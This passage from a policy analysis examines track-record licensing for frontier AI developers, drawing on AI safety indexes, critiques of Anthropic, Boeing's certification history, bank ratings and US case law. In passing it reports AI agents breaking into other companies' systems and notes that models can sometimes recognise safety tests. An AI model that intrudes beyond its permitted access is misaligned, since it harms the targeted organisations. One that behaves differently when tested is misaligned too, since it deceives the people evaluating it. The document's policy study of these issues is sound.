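| OpenAI | C+ | C | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C | B- |
| Meta | D | D+ | D- | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D- | C- | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | C- | D |
| xAI | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | D- |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | D- |

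About half of the index's indicators concern information sharing, safety frameworks and governance, which are mostly about what a company has written down or how it is organised. The part on current harms includes models' results on safety benchmarks, but the index doesn't measure how often a company's models cause harm in use.

The panel stopped collecting evidence on June 3, 2026, before any of the summer's disclosures. Anthropic's January incident and OpenAI's RubyGems incident had already happened by then, but the panel couldn't take them into account because experts can grade only what a company has found and published.

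The index does record companies' retreats from safety promises, which an incident count would miss. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped promises to unilaterally stop development if their models became too dangerous. *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (Axios, 2026) treats this as a sign that voluntary safety measures are eroding before governments have replaced them. A regulator might reasonably trust a company less after it breaks a promise.

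*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they make public. The average score was 41, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored highest, at 95, and xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

Only two of the index's 100 questions cover incidents, one on whether a company discloses security incidents and one on whether it discloses misuse. They count for as much as the two on the water and energy used in training. IBM's score therefore shows that it publishes a great deal, but is little help in deciding whether its next model is safe. A company that disclosed ten break-ins could score higher than one that disclosed none. That is sensible for an index of openness, but a simple incident-based licence would favour the company that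 disclosed none.

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report in 2025, down from 74% the year before. Wan and colleagues found that companies score considerably higher on the index when they prepare their own reports and deal more with the researchers, so the index partly measures effort. A licensing authority could require reports from all of these companies.

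A newer scorecard rates models' behaviour instead of companies' documents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) describes large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents, with models whose weights anyone can download faring worst. This is closer to what licensing requires, because a company can't improve its score just by publishing more. However, the scorecard still measures behaviour in tests, which models can sometimes recognise.

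### The best grade and "not a safe AI company"

On November 18, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company." They accuse the company of racing to build AI that can improve itself while warning that such AI could escape human control. They also accuse it of quietly weakening its safety pledges and lobbying for rules that suit it.

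The Center for AI Safety led the effort, and *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports more than 1,000 signatories within a week. The signatories don't agree on much else about AI. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that they include Guillaume Verdon, known online as Beff Jezos, who wants AI development to go faster. Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, and Igor Babuschkin, who helped found xAI, one of Anthropic's competitors, also signed.

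Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, signed the statement four months after the institute's index had ranked Anthropic first. These are consistent, since the index's best grade was a C+ and a company can be safer than its rivals without being safe enough. A regulator that compared companies with each other would have put Anthropic in its top tier, but one that required a fixed standard of safety might have put no company there.

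Anthropic had already defended its record in September, after a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and accused it of "gambling with our lives". According to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, the company cited its tests for dangerous capabilities and its responsible scaling policy, which sets out when it would slow development or strengthen safeguards. The safety index criticises the latest version of that policy for weakening the commitment to pause, so critics could cite the same policy as evidence of a bad record.

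Some of Anthropic's own staff agree with part of the criticism. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, wrote that the company doesn't yet have a plan for keeping superintelligent AI under control, Fortune (2026) reported. His concern is about future models, so a count of past incidents couldn't confirm or refute it. The signed statement doesn't mention any of the break-ins. Its signatories judge Anthropic by what it is trying to build and the promises it has weakened, so a perfect incident record would probably not have changed their minds.

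## How would newcomers get in, and could a large firm be demoted?

A company that trains its first frontier model in 2027 will have no record of incidents or safe releases for a regulator to assess. The hypothetical three-tier licence would put it in tier 1, where it would need approval for every model. An established rival in tier 3 could release a model and be audited afterwards.

### The price of having no record

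Suppose approval takes 90 days. If the newcomer and the rival finish equally good models on the same day, the rival has three months to sign up customers before the newcomer can sell anything. The newcomer would wait 90 days for each of its first two models and 30 days for each of its next two, in tier 2, for a total of 240 days even if none of the four models ever hurt anybody.

Discussing AI licensing in general, Smith warned that overbroad restrictions or very complex rules could "lock in the dominance of a handful of powerful companies". Even a licence with the same terms for everyone burdens newcomers more, because a big company can spread the fixed costs over more customers. A track-record licence would widen the gap, since the established company's burden shrinks as its record grows.

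Nobody has measured this effect for AI, because no government has run such a licensing scheme. It may be small at the frontier, because a company that can afford to build a frontier system can probably survive a three-month wait. Companies without that much money would usually spend less than the kind of threshold that Ball and Ramakrishnan propose, so they would need no licence.

The rule for where companies start might matter more than how long they wait to move up. If the regulator gave credit for releases from before the licence existed, today's leading companies could enter at tier 3 based on years when hardly anyone had to report an incident, and no later company could do the same. Starting everyone in tier 1 would be fairer at first, but a company founded a few years later would still start behind those that had already moved up.

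Keeping newcomers out would also make demotion harder. If only three companies sell frontier models, a regulator would be reluctant to demote one because its customers would have few alternatives.

### Earning a first record

A regulator could grant newcomers a provisional licence that covers a single model and expires after, say, a year. This is less risky for the regulator because it can let the licence lapse without having to prove anything. The newcomer can enter the market and collect the evidence it needs for a full licence.

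The regulator could also let a newcomer release to a limited number of users straight away. Suppose it allows 10,000 users at first and raises the limit tenfold after each month without a serious incident. The developer could reach 10 million users after three months, about as long as it would have waited for approval, and both it and the regulator would have learned from the limited release.

A cap on users limits only some dangers, though. Ten thousand early customers may include nobody who wants to build a weapon, so a month without incidents is weak evidence that the safeguards against weapon-building work. To test them, the regulator would have to put its own attackers among the early users. A cap also doesn't prevent an agent from breaking into other companies' systems, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had no customers.

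A newcomer could instead substitute tests for experience, as Boeing did for the 777. But Boeing had learned from its earlier aircraft, and a new company has no earlier models to learn from. A regulator could partly make up for this by sharing what it had learned from other developers' incidents. It could also pay for some of the tests, since expensive tests are also a barrier to entry.

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a study of the American legal obstacles to restricting dangerous AI, suggests modelling safety tests on industry standards such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks. That would help the government show in court that its rules are narrowly aimed, but it would also let two incumbents set the tests for their future competitors. A regulator that took this advice should at least allow other ways to demonstrate safety.

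### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish a model's weights, so anyone can download or modify the model, as Smith notes of Meta's Llama models. Even if a regulator demoted such a developer the day after a release, the demotion would restrict only the developer's next release and would not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

Suppose a model has a flaw that would cause one serious incident a year on average. If the developer runs the model on its own computers and withdraws it after a month, the expected number of incidents is one-twelfth of an incident. If people instead keep using downloaded copies at the same rate for five years, the expected number is five, or 60 times as many.

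Publishing a model's weights would also make the developer's track record less reliable. The developer can't see what people do with their copies, so it can't report how much they use the model or how often it fails. Its log might show unusually few failures for that reason alone.

Permission to publish weights should therefore be separate from a developer's tier, and the regulator should decide it model by model. Mark and Scher likewise treat the release of weights and access through the developer's own service as separate points at which a government could require approval. Testers would need to examine the model with its safeguards removed, because some people who download it will remove them. A year of safe operation as a hosted service would be useful evidence, but part of that record would reflect safeguards that a downloader can remove.

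A ban on publishing model weights would hurt newcomers, among others, because a small company can build a product on somebody else's published weights without spending a fortune on training. A sensible compromise is to judge each release by what is already public. If people can already download an equally capable model, one more adds little danger. The first release of a model with a new dangerous capability deserves much more caution, whatever the developer's record.

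### Boeing loses a power and gets it back

The FAA lets some companies' staff do certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, a unit that the FAA describes as independent within the company used to issue airworthiness certificates, which confirm that an individual new plane is safe to fly. The FAA took back that work for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production defects.

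Boeing kept its broader authorization, which the FAA renewed for three years in May 2025, but it still couldn't issue airworthiness certificates for 737 MAX and 787 aircraft. From September 29, 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue them for some of those aircraft, with the company and the agency taking alternate weeks.

This arrangement was clever because it let the FAA compare production quality when it issued the certificates with production quality when Boeing did. On July 17, the FAA (2026) announced that its findings over the previous eight months had been comparable in both cases. Three days later, Boeing regained the power to issue certificates for every new 737 MAX and 787. The company had been without that power for about six years on the MAX and three on the 787 before the FAA partially restored it for the trial, which lasted most of another year.

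The comparison is decent evidence that Boeing's staff weren't approving worse planes, but Boeing knew which weeks were its own and badly wanted to pass. The FAA didn't give a defect rate that Boeing had to reach in either announcement, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was.

The trial was also about production, while the MAX crashes involved flight-control software that was part of the plane's design, and a factory can build a flawed design perfectly. Airways, a trade magazine, points out that the returned power covers individual aircraft and not the designs. An AI regulator would need to make the same distinction. If a developer's staff reliably spot faulty updates, that is a reason to let them approve updates, but a much weaker reason to let them approve a new generation of models.

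Alternating weeks worked because Boeing finishes planes all the time. A developer with two big releases a year would need decades to produce a similar comparison. It would make more sense for the developer's and regulator's evaluators to test the same model separately, then compare their findings.

### Nearly half of the big banks fell below the line

American banking has a demotion rule that affects far more firms. The Federal Reserve rates the parent companies of large banks on capital, on liquidity, and on governance and controls. The lower two of the four possible ratings are Deficient-1, for problems that put the firm's future soundness at significant risk, and Deficient-2, for problems that already threaten its soundness. Under the old test, a firm lost its "well managed" status if it received either of these ratings in even one area.

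A well-managed group can gain the right to underwrite securities and to buy certain financial companies without asking the Federal Reserve first. A group that loses its well-managed status faces limits on new activities and acquisitions, and some of its applications take longer, but it can keep taking deposits and making loans.

In the third quarter of 2025, 17 of the 36 firms under this system lacked the status, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2025). Losing it seems to slow a firm's growth. Firms that lost the status grew their assets by an average of 3.5% in the year before and 1.1% in the year after, while firms that never lost it grew by 6.7% a year. The Federal Reserve cautions that the problems behind a downgrade could themselves have slowed growth. They probably did to some extent, since the demoted firms were already growing more slowly than the others.

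In November 2025 the Federal Reserve's board voted six to one to let a firm with one Deficient-1 rating still count as well managed (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2025). On the third-quarter figures, seven of the 17 firms would pass at the parent-company level, but four of those would still fail because of a poor rating elsewhere in the group, so 14 would not count as well managed. *Fed's new LFI regime most lenient since 2020* reports that the share of firms failing the test is set to be the smallest since at least 2020.

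The board argued that the old test no longer reflected firms' actual condition. The firms that failed it held more capital relative to their risks than the others, by about three percentage points. One commenter made the strong objection that Congress requires a firm to be both "well capitalized" and "well managed", and that plenty of capital doesn't prove competent management. Other commenters noted that the parent of Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in 2023, would have counted as well managed under the new test. The board answered that the failure involved much more than whether the parent had that status.

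Michael Barr, the governor who voted against the change, objected that a bank could count as well managed under the new test despite material weaknesses in its capital planning and serious failings in cybersecurity, internal audit and money-laundering controls (*Statement on Large Financial Institution Rating Framework by Governor Michael S. Barr*, 2025). He also objected that the board had dropped its presumption that a Deficient-1 rating leads to enforcement action, which reduces the urgency of fixing the problem.

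Barr also thinks the change is unlawful, because the statute requires a satisfactory rating for management "if such a rating is given" and he considers the governance rating to be one. The board says none of its three ratings is a management rating, because each covers some aspects of management. So even a demotion test that Congress wrote into law can depend on how the regulator labels its own scores.

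Smaller banks also have an interest in this. Barr quotes their trade association, which objected that a lower standard for big banks would speed up mergers. Newcomers to AI could make the same complaint if a regulator was lenient with the leading developers.

### What made demotion possible

Both regulators took away one privilege and left the firm in business. The FAA's own inspectors issued the certificates instead, so Boeing could still deliver planes. A regulator is much more likely to use a penalty like this than one that shuts a company down. According to a commenter on the banking rule, the Federal Reserve has never revoked the financial holding company status that lets groups do a wider range of business. In the invented licence, a developer that falls from tier 3 to tier 2 must give 30 days' notice for each model, which is mild enough for a regulator to use.

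The regulators also gathered their own information. FAA inspectors watched assembly lines, and bank examiners rated banks on more than whether they had failed. OSHA reacted slowly to bad injury rates partly because it waited for averages over several years, while California suspended Cruise within weeks of a single crash. An AI regulator that heard from developers only at each release would struggle to act between releases.

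Demotion creates work for the regulator. When the FAA took back the job of issuing Boeing's certificates, it needed people who could do it, and it later said that returning the job to Boeing would let it move inspectors to earlier stages of production. Smith observes that machine learning expertise is concentrated in industry and academia and scarce in the federal government. If an AI regulator demoted three developers to tier 1 and couldn't staff the reviews, applications would pile up, and the regulator would face pressure to promote the companies to clear the backlog.

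The banking case also suggests that when a rule demotes nearly half of an industry's biggest firms, somebody will propose changing it, perhaps with good reason. An AI rule that demoted every developer whose model broke into another organisation could have faced this pressure almost immediately. It would have caught OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, based on what they disclosed in the summer of 2026. A regulator with several small penalties could have responded to all four without demoting most of the leading developers or rewriting its test.

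### What American courts might require

A regulator would need a law from Congress and would then have to satisfy the courts. A company that already holds a licence has something to lose, so the constitutional guarantee of due process applies. Mark and Scher cite a 1971 Supreme Court case in which Georgia suspended the licence of any uninsured driver involved in an accident, without considering who was at fault, unless the driver put up money to cover possible damages. The Court ruled that Georgia had to hold a hearing on whether the driver might be liable before suspending the licence.

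The invented licence has much the same weakness as Georgia's law, because it demotes a developer after any serious incident, regardless of who was to blame. A court might well require a hearing before demotion. In an emergency the government can act before the hearing, as it does when it seizes diseased food. The regulator could suspend a developer's release rights at once if a model posed an imminent danger, and decide on demotion after hearing both sides.

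Expiry dates on licences would make it easier for the government to demote a firm. In a 1972 case, a university declined to renew a lecturer's one-year contract and gave no reason. The Supreme Court held that the lecturer had no right to a hearing, because his claim to the job had ended with the contract. Mark and Scher conclude that licences should lapse unless the regulator renews them. This would also give a hostile official an easy way to get rid of a company, so the law should still specify the grounds for refusing renewal.

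Developers might also argue that a licence restricts free speech. The Supreme Court has never decided whether software or a model's output counts as speech. Mark and Scher think training algorithms probably count as speech, since engineers write them and discuss them with one another, but that model weights probably don't, since they are instructions to a machine. If a court found that a licence restricted speech, it would generally expect clear standards, prompt decisions and a right to appeal to a judge, and the government would have to justify each refusal.

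A court would scrutinize rules about what a model may say most closely. A ban on instructions for bioweapons might have to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. Mark and Scher expect that the government could meet this test for bioweapons, but that some judges would find loss of control too abstract. They wrote in September 2025, before the break-ins of 2026 gave the government more concrete examples to cite. Demoting a developer because its agent broke into a company is also easier to defend than demoting it for what its chatbot said.

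Clear standards are hard to keep current when the technology changes quickly. According to Mark and Scher, a significant new federal rule can spend up to 90 days in White House review, 30 to 60 days in public comment, and then up to 90 more days in review. A regulator that wanted to change its demotion test could wait eight months, and developers might release several models in that time. Congress could exempt the regulator from some of these steps.

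A demoted company might complain that the regulator had singled it out. In 2000, the Supreme Court allowed a similar claim by a homeowner whose village had demanded a 33-foot strip of land in return for a water connection, but only 15 feet from others. Mark and Scher think an AI developer would be very unlikely to win on this ground. But a track-record licence treats firms differently by design, so the regulator should keep careful evidence of why each firm is in its tier.

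### When the government dislikes the safeguards

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has already tested some of these arguments, although it is not about a licence. In March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance.

Later that month Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the government's measures. According to Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, she found that Anthropic was likely to win its claims on free speech, due process and administrative law. In August she struck down one of the two designations as unlawful retaliation for the company's views on AI safety. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*,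 2026). The majority thought Hegseth could reasonably fear that an overly constrained model might shut down in the middle of an operation.

Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to reconsider the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). Morse (2026) argues in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court will probably do so, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

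The government counted a developer's refusal to loosen its safeguards against it, and one court accepted that as reasonable. If a licensing law let officials demote a company for being "unreliable" or "a security risk", they could demote one for the same kind of refusal. Courts might give them less freedom than the Pentagon, which was choosing what to buy, because a regulator can keep a product off the whole market. A closed list of grounds, such as named types of incident and false reports, would make such demotions harder, and so would an agency whose head the president can't easily dismiss.
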